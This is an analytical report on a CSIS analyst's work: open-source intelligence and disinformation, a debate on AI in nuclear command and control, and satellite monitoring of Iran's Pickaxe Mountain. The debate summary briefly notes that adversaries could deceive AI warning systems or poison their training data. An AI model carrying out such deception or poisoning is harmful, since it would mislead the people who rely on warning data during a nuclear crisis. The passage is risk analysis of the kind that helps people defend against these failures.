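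He suggested that Washington relax its limits on the resolution of commercial satellite images, help develop standards for OSINT, and share intelligence agencies' best practices through public workshops. Better standards would probably reduce mistakes but would not necessarily catch an adversary who plants convincing false material, a problem he doesn't discuss in detail.

That omission matters more for the 2024 paper. In the 2023 essay, Rodgers describes intelligence agencies checking open-source claims, while in 2024 he suggests that open-source analysts could verify information for a public that distrusts the government. Bellingcat's work on Douma relied on social media, where the false claims were also spreading. Gamberini and Anderson (2024) warned a NATO committee in *Russian and Other (Dis)information Undermining WMD Arms Control* that false information "corrupts the value of open-source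 information". Open-source analysts can still help verify information, but they need to check where their material comes from as well as what it seems to show.

### AI in his work on disinformation

Neither text has much on AI. The 2023 essay mentions machine learning once, in a list of analysts' tools. At the end of the 2024 paper, Rodgers predicts that systems such as ChatGPT will make it easy to draft hundreds of false stories, and that deepfakes of political leaders could make crises worse. He calls ChatGPT "artificial general intelligence", but that term means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and ChatGPT could not do that in January 2024.

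His cases only partly support the prediction. Making text easier to produce would help Russia try out more stories, but the Douma and laboratory claims were most successful when well-known Americans repeated them, and producing more text would not guarantee that.

More recent work on nuclear crises also addresses the amount of information. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information, speed up escalation and amplify blind spots in human thinking, even if no one intends to deceive. Their article is an analysis and does not measure the effects of AI-made disinformation.

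### AI in nuclear command and control

Rodgers has made no traceable public statement about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and CSIS lists no publication of his on the subject. PONI held a debate on January 24, 2025, on whether the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems. The transcript, CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), does not mention Rodgers.

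Sarah Mineiro, who runs the company Tanagra Enterprises and is an outside associate of CSIS, spoke in favour. She supported using AI in almost every part of NC3 except the automated release of nuclear weapons, though she said she was probably exaggerating a little for the debate. She had three main arguments:

- NC3 already uses AI, for example to process data from missile-warning sensors.
- A president might have only 25 to 30 minutes to respond to an incoming long-range missile. If AI identified the missile and worked out its path faster, people would have more of that time to think.
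- AI can improve planning, wargames and exercises.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, spoke against. He argued that AI is too unreliable for a system that must never fail, and that keeping a person in charge may not help. In 2003, the highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while human operators were nominally in control. AI also performs badly in situations unlike its training data, and there is no data from a nuclear war. A system could therefore work well in peacetime, win its operators' trust and then fail in a crisis.

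Scharre contrasted this with the decision of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a warning of five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov thought a real surprise attack would involve far more missiles and knew the warning system was new, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre doubted an AI would have understood this context. He added that adversaries could deceive an AI system or poison its training data.

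AI has improved considerably since the debate, so Scharre's general claims about its reliability may be out of date. The lack of data is a more lasting problem, because engineers can't test a system in a real nuclear war. Simulations could supply some of that data, but only if their designers correctly anticipate how a crisis would unfold.

The two speakers agreed more by the end. Scharre accepted AI for designing chips, flying aircraft on autopilot and spotting mobile missile launchers. Mineiro said AI becomes less appropriate closer to the decision to use a weapon, and she did not want it to help devise the nuclear response. She also conceded that if AI contributed to a bad decision, investigators could not always trace who was ultimately responsible. They still disagreed about the information that reaches a president during an attack. Mineiro thought faster analysis would give leaders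 more time, while Scharre worried that leaders would not know whether to trust it.

Scharre has been less absolute elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), he and Michael Depp wrote that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient, if governments used it properly. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp called the agreement a valuable first step in War on the Rocks in 2026, with much work still to do.

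Rodgers's closest documented link to the subject is editorial. *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a PONI collection by 20 early-career authors, thanks him and other PONI staff for proofreading and feedback. It includes a chapter by Andrew Fishberg on AI in nuclear arms control, but the acknowledgement does not show whether Rodgers agrees with that chapter.

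## Satellite monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme

In his recent work on Iran, Rodgers applies the open-source methods he discussed in 2023 and 2024. He and his CSIS colleagues have used satellite images to follow construction at Pickaxe Mountain, which international inspectors have never entered. He has also written about what the United States could do about Iran's enriched uranium.

### Pickaxe Mountain after the June 2025 strikes

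Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, is about two kilometres south of the Natanz enrichment plant. Enrichment, usually done by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, increases the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. In July 2020 a fire, probably sabotage, damaged the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled its centrifuges. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the nuclear programme, said Iran would build a larger and more modern hall inside the mountain. In 2021 Iran said it intended to carry out nuclear activities there. *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026) reports that the IAEA has received no other information about the site's purpose.

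Pickaxe Mountain became more important in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan in Operation Midnight Hammer. Neither country is known to have bombed the mountain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes it as a possible place to rebuild the whole process, from making components to enriching uranium, because most of Iran's other centrifuge facilities had been destroyed. Iran also still had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to about 90 percent.

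### The autumn 2025 analysis

In October 2025, CSIS published an analysis in which Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images from June 30 and September 30. They saw almost no repair work at the three bombed sites. Iran had not replaced the transformers and generators at Natanz, and debris still blocked roads at Isfahan.

At Pickaxe Mountain, by contrast, a security wall now surrounded the entire site. Iran had extended two of the five tunnel entrances, one on the east side and one on the west, and was covering the extensions with gravel and sand. A bank of earth stood in front of the only southern entrance, which suggested that Iran was not actively using it.

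Rodgers and Bermudez thought Iran might be finishing the centrifuge assembly hall it had announced, relocating other work, such as the uranium metallurgy that the strikes had destroyed at Isfahan, or building a secret enrichment plant. They could not tell which from the images.

Israel said it had killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists, and Iran had arrested more than 700 people accused of spying. Rodgers and Bermudez also expected the loss of expertise and the distrust among those who remained, neither visible in satellite imagery, to slow any rebuilding.

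Their claim that Iran had "stepped up" construction is disputed. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso also studied images from September 2025 in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, but found neither that the site had expanded nor that work had sped up. They thought construction was in its late stages and in line with activity before the war. Most of the wall was already standing in March 2025, with gaps on the western side.

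Albright and his co-authors have the better evidence on whether Iran was building faster than before, because their institute had followed the site since 2020. Comparing images from June 30 and September 30 can show only what Iran built in those three months.

Albright and colleagues also worried about a separate tunnel complex nearby, which dates from 2007 and is not discussed in either CSIS analysis. Iran was reinforcing the tunnel entrances with thick concrete slabs, and a truck had left the area four days before the US strikes. They asked whether Iran had moved enriched uranium or equipment into those tunnels.

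### The September 2026 analysis

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. On September 9, CSIS published a longer study of Pickaxe Mountain by Rodgers, Comstock and Bermudez. Its six-year record let them judge the pace of work much better than two images could.

They combined three types of evidence:

1. **Radar.** Sentinel-1 satellites carry synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud. The radar sends pulses to the ground and measures how strongly they return. Flat, undisturbed desert looks dark, while buildings, walls and other hard structures look bright. The authors used change detection, comparing images from different dates to find what had altered.
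2. **Medium-resolution optical images.** They did the same with Sentinel-2 pictures, which have a resolution of 10 metres. These helped them follow how much bare soil was exposed.
3. **High-resolution images.** An Airbus image from July 9, 2026 and a Satellogic image from August 9 gave them a closer view of what had caused the changes.

The radar and Sentinel-2 images showed three phases:

- From 2020 to April 2024, Iran did the heavy construction, including the roads, and exposed a lot of soil.
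- From April 2024 to January 2026, there was less change, apart from the work in late 2025.
- From January 2026, the radar showed heavy use of every road corridor at once and more hard surfaces near the tunnel entrances.

The second phase includes the months in which Rodgers and Bermudez reported faster construction. The longer record therefore fits fairly well with Albright and colleagues' view that Iran was not doing much more than before, although satellites could have missed faster work underground.

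The authors describe the third phase as having the most road activity in the site's history, but elsewhere they make the weaker claim that it had the most activity of its kind since the initial construction.

#### Why the authors think digging has slowed

In the third phase, radar returns became stronger while the amount of bare soil fell. Digging and road-building normally expose fresh earth, as they did in the first phase, so the stronger returns probably came from something hard covering or standing on ground that Iran had already cleared. It could be concrete, compacted earth, vehicles or building materials.

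Radar can't easily distinguish between these. A smooth paved road can look dark because it reflects the pulse away from the satellite, so vehicles and materials may account for much of the brighter signal.

High-resolution images of Pickaxe Mountain showed new concrete on the roads and around the entrances, and Iran had flattened or removed piles of excavated rock. The southern and eastern entrances were more heavily fortified than in September 2025. The authors saw no change at the Natanz plant itself, which suggests that the surge was specific to Pickaxe Mountain.

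They concluded that Iran had probably moved from excavation to building inside the tunnels, while still reinforcing the outside. This is plausible, but they could not see the interior work. Clearing away the rock piles could also make any further tunnelling harder to detect.

Construction continued after June 17, when Iran agreed in a memorandum with the United States to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme. Images from late June showed vehicles on the roads to the western entrances, according to the Institute for Science and International Security in Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?*. It is unclear from the wording CSIS quotes whether the continued construction broke the agreement, because "status quo" could mean freezing the site as it was or continuing work already under way.

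### What the images cannot show

In July 2026, Norman and colleagues reported that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain after the June 2025 war. The CSIS analysts could neither confirm nor refute this. They doubted that Iran was enriching uranium there yet, because construction was continuous, security inside the site had not increased, and they saw no vehicles or equipment unrelated to construction. Albright (2026), in *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain*, also judged that the facility was not yet operational.

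Both the Israeli claim and this assessment could be true, since Iran could store centrifuges in a tunnel long before it was ready to run them. The transfer allegedly took place in autumn 2025, and the two new high-resolution images are from the following summer, so they would not show it. The authors said they would need to study daily activity at the site to learn more about how Iran uses it.

President Trump was also unsure about the centrifuges, saying that Iran "may have" moved them but that the United States did not have it "on record", according to Sutherland and Cleary (2026) in *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?* He thought the location of the uranium mattered more.

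In September 2025, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said satellite images were not enough to determine what was happening at the site and called for IAEA inspectors to check. Rodgers and his co-authors replied that Iran was demanding transparency while banning the inspectors who could provide it.

Pezeshkian was right about the images, and the authors also wrote that open-source evidence could not fully reveal the site's purpose. But his argument is a reason to let inspectors in, which Iran has not done. The site's closeness to Natanz made the authors suspicious, but it is weak evidence because a replacement for a Natanz workshop would naturally be nearby.

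#### Depth and bombs

Rodgers and his co-authors explain that the amount of rock Iran has removed can help analysts estimate how much space it has dug out, but not how deep the tunnels are. A tunnel of a given size produces about the same amount of rock whether it runs down, up or straight ahead. Some open-source analysts rely partly on the amount of rock when they estimate that the tunnels are 80 to 100 metres underground.

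The largest US conventional bunker-buster, the 30,000-pound GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, can reportedly go 60 metres into the ground before it explodes. If the depth estimates are right, it would stop 20 to 40 metres short of the tunnels. Pickaxe Mountain is also granite, which would probably make the bomb stop sooner.

However, depth did not protect Fordow, which was reportedly at least 80 metres underground. The United States dropped 12 of these bombs there, aiming at a ventilation shaft. One bomb made a crater and a second fell into it, so the blast travelled further down. The attack required detailed intelligence about the building. It is unclear whether Pickaxe Mountain has a similar weak point, and Iran has probably learned from the attack. Pickaxe Mountain's tunnel entrances also have a U-shaped bend, which could stop a missile from flying straight in and weaken a blast from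 outside.

The authors thought the Pentagon might prefer to collapse the entrances with cruise missiles, as it did at Isfahan. That would block access for a time without destroying what is inside. They concluded that bombing Iran every few months was unsustainable and that only a verifiable agreement was likely to last.

### Iran's uranium and the options for the United States

Earlier in 2026, Rodgers had been more open to military action. In *Trump May Seize Iran's Nuclear Stockpile*, written for CSIS on March 13, two weeks into the war, he discussed a possible operation to seize Iran's enriched uranium. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said about half was in tunnels near Isfahan. Rodgers thought the rest could be under rubble at Natanz or Fordow, in Pickaxe Mountain or at another secret site.

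He was worried about three outcomes:

- Iran could rush to build crude bombs from the 60 percent material. They would be too large for a missile but might fit on a truck. Iran would first have to turn the uranium gas into metal, and it no longer had the facilities to do so.
- If the government survived, it could rebuild some enrichment capacity and produce enough 90 percent uranium for about ten weapons.
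- If the government collapsed, the uranium could end up with armed groups or rogue military factions, though they would need considerable expertise to use it.

Rodgers exaggerated the power of the crude device. He wrote that it would have a relatively small nuclear yield but could be several thousand times more powerful than any non-nuclear explosive. The largest US conventional bomb by blast is equal to about 11 tons of TNT, so a device several thousand times more powerful would exceed the Hiroshima bomb.

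He cited Project Sapphire, in which the United States took about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan in 1994, as a precedent for removing the material. The work in Kazakhstan took about six weeks and needed three large cargo aircraft and 448 shipping containers. Kazakhstan cooperated, whereas Iran was a war zone. Removal from Iran could be easier in one respect, because its uranium was reportedly all in one chemical form, uranium hexafluoride, in cylinders about the size of a propane tank.

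Rodgers said success would require reliable intelligence on where the uranium was, complete control of the air, and an agreement with the IAEA on how to handle it. Even then, the operation could need more than a thousand people and take a long time. He also warned of a chemical hazard if the gas met oxygen, though the hazard actually comes from uranium hexafluoride reacting with moisture in the air. Experts interviewed for the Associated Press's *Securing Iran's enriched uranium by force would be risky and complex* described similar dangers and troop numbers.

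He still thought a seizure deserved "serious consideration" if it could succeed, because leaving the material in Iran was too dangerous. But he also said that the location of half the uranium was unknown in open sources.

Three weeks later, he and Williams compared the alternatives in CSIS's *Options for the United States to Resolve the Iran Nuclear Challenge*.

| Option | What it would involve | Main costs and risks |
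|---|---|---|
| Bomb the underground sites | A sustained air campaign, then monitoring and more strikes if Iran starts to dig | Least costly politically, but may bury the uranium without destroying it |
| Blow them up from inside | A large ground force secures the area while specialists enter the tunnels | Danger to troops, and no proof that all the uranium is gone |
| Seize the uranium | Troops open the tunnels and take the material out of Iran for dilution | Hundreds or thousands of troops, with slow aircraft and convoys exposed to attack |
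| Negotiate | Iran dismantles its facilities under inspection, and any enrichment is conditional or run by a regional consortium | Deep distrust, with Iran insisting on enrichment and Israel opposed to any |
| Declare the problem solved (the "fig leaf") | The war ends with the uranium still in Iran | Iran is likely to pursue a secret programme, leading to repeated strikes |

Williams and Rodgers recommended a combination they called "bury, bind, and bargain". The United States might bomb the known sites again so that Iran would have to dig for a long time to reach the uranium, and satellites could monitor the sites for any attempt. The IAEA would then oversee the removal of what was left of the programme. Washington would also negotiate over enrichment, perhaps starting with the regional consortium.

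This plan avoids the most dangerous ground operations, but it works only for uranium whose location is known. Burial is also temporary. Rodgers noted in March that Iran had dug out old tunnel entrances near Isfahan since the 2025 strikes.

The two commentaries differ in how much they emphasize a seizure, which the April one discusses mainly as a possibility if the war escalated to involve ground troops. Rodgers may have changed his mind, or the difference may come from writing with Williams.

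The June memorandum tried part of the diplomatic option. It required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and it temporarily waived US sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Fighting resumed on July 7.

### Press coverage

CSIS lists 44 press items for Rodgers. Six of the latest eight, including an appearance on CNN, are from September 9 and 10, when the second Pickaxe Mountain study came out. The New York Post had cited him in July on the idea of seizing the uranium.

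The coverage was not always accurate. The Washington Times (2025) placed Pickaxe Mountain just north of Isfahan, apparently confusing it with another tunnel site in the October 2025 analysis. In September 2026, CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* reported that the authors could not confirm the centrifuge claim. The Jerusalem Post's *Grossi* quoted them as saying that the site "is not yet capable of enrichment work", but left out that the evidence only suggested this.

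### Events since September 2026

On September 10, Grossi said that satellite images showed construction at the site and that the IAEA had still not inspected it. Four days later, Iran's foreign ministry called reports of activity there baseless, according to Ammon News' *Iran says reports about activity in Pickaxe Mountain are baseless* (2026). The denial is hard to reconcile with the images, at least regarding construction.

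Trump has kept threatening to attack. In mid-October he said the United States might have to strike Pickaxe Mountain, but that he was not considering ground troops (Reuters, *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026). If he sends no ground troops, that rules out Williams and Rodgers's options of seizing the uranium or blowing up the tunnels from inside.

US forces had still not hit Pickaxe Mountain by November 1, according to i24NEWS's *Trump says Iran talks progressing, singles out Pickaxe Mountain as potential target* (2026), and negotiations were continuing. On November 27, Cedar News' *Trump floats strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reported that Trump had again raised the idea of a strike without committing to it, saying he wanted to give Tehran another chance to change course.
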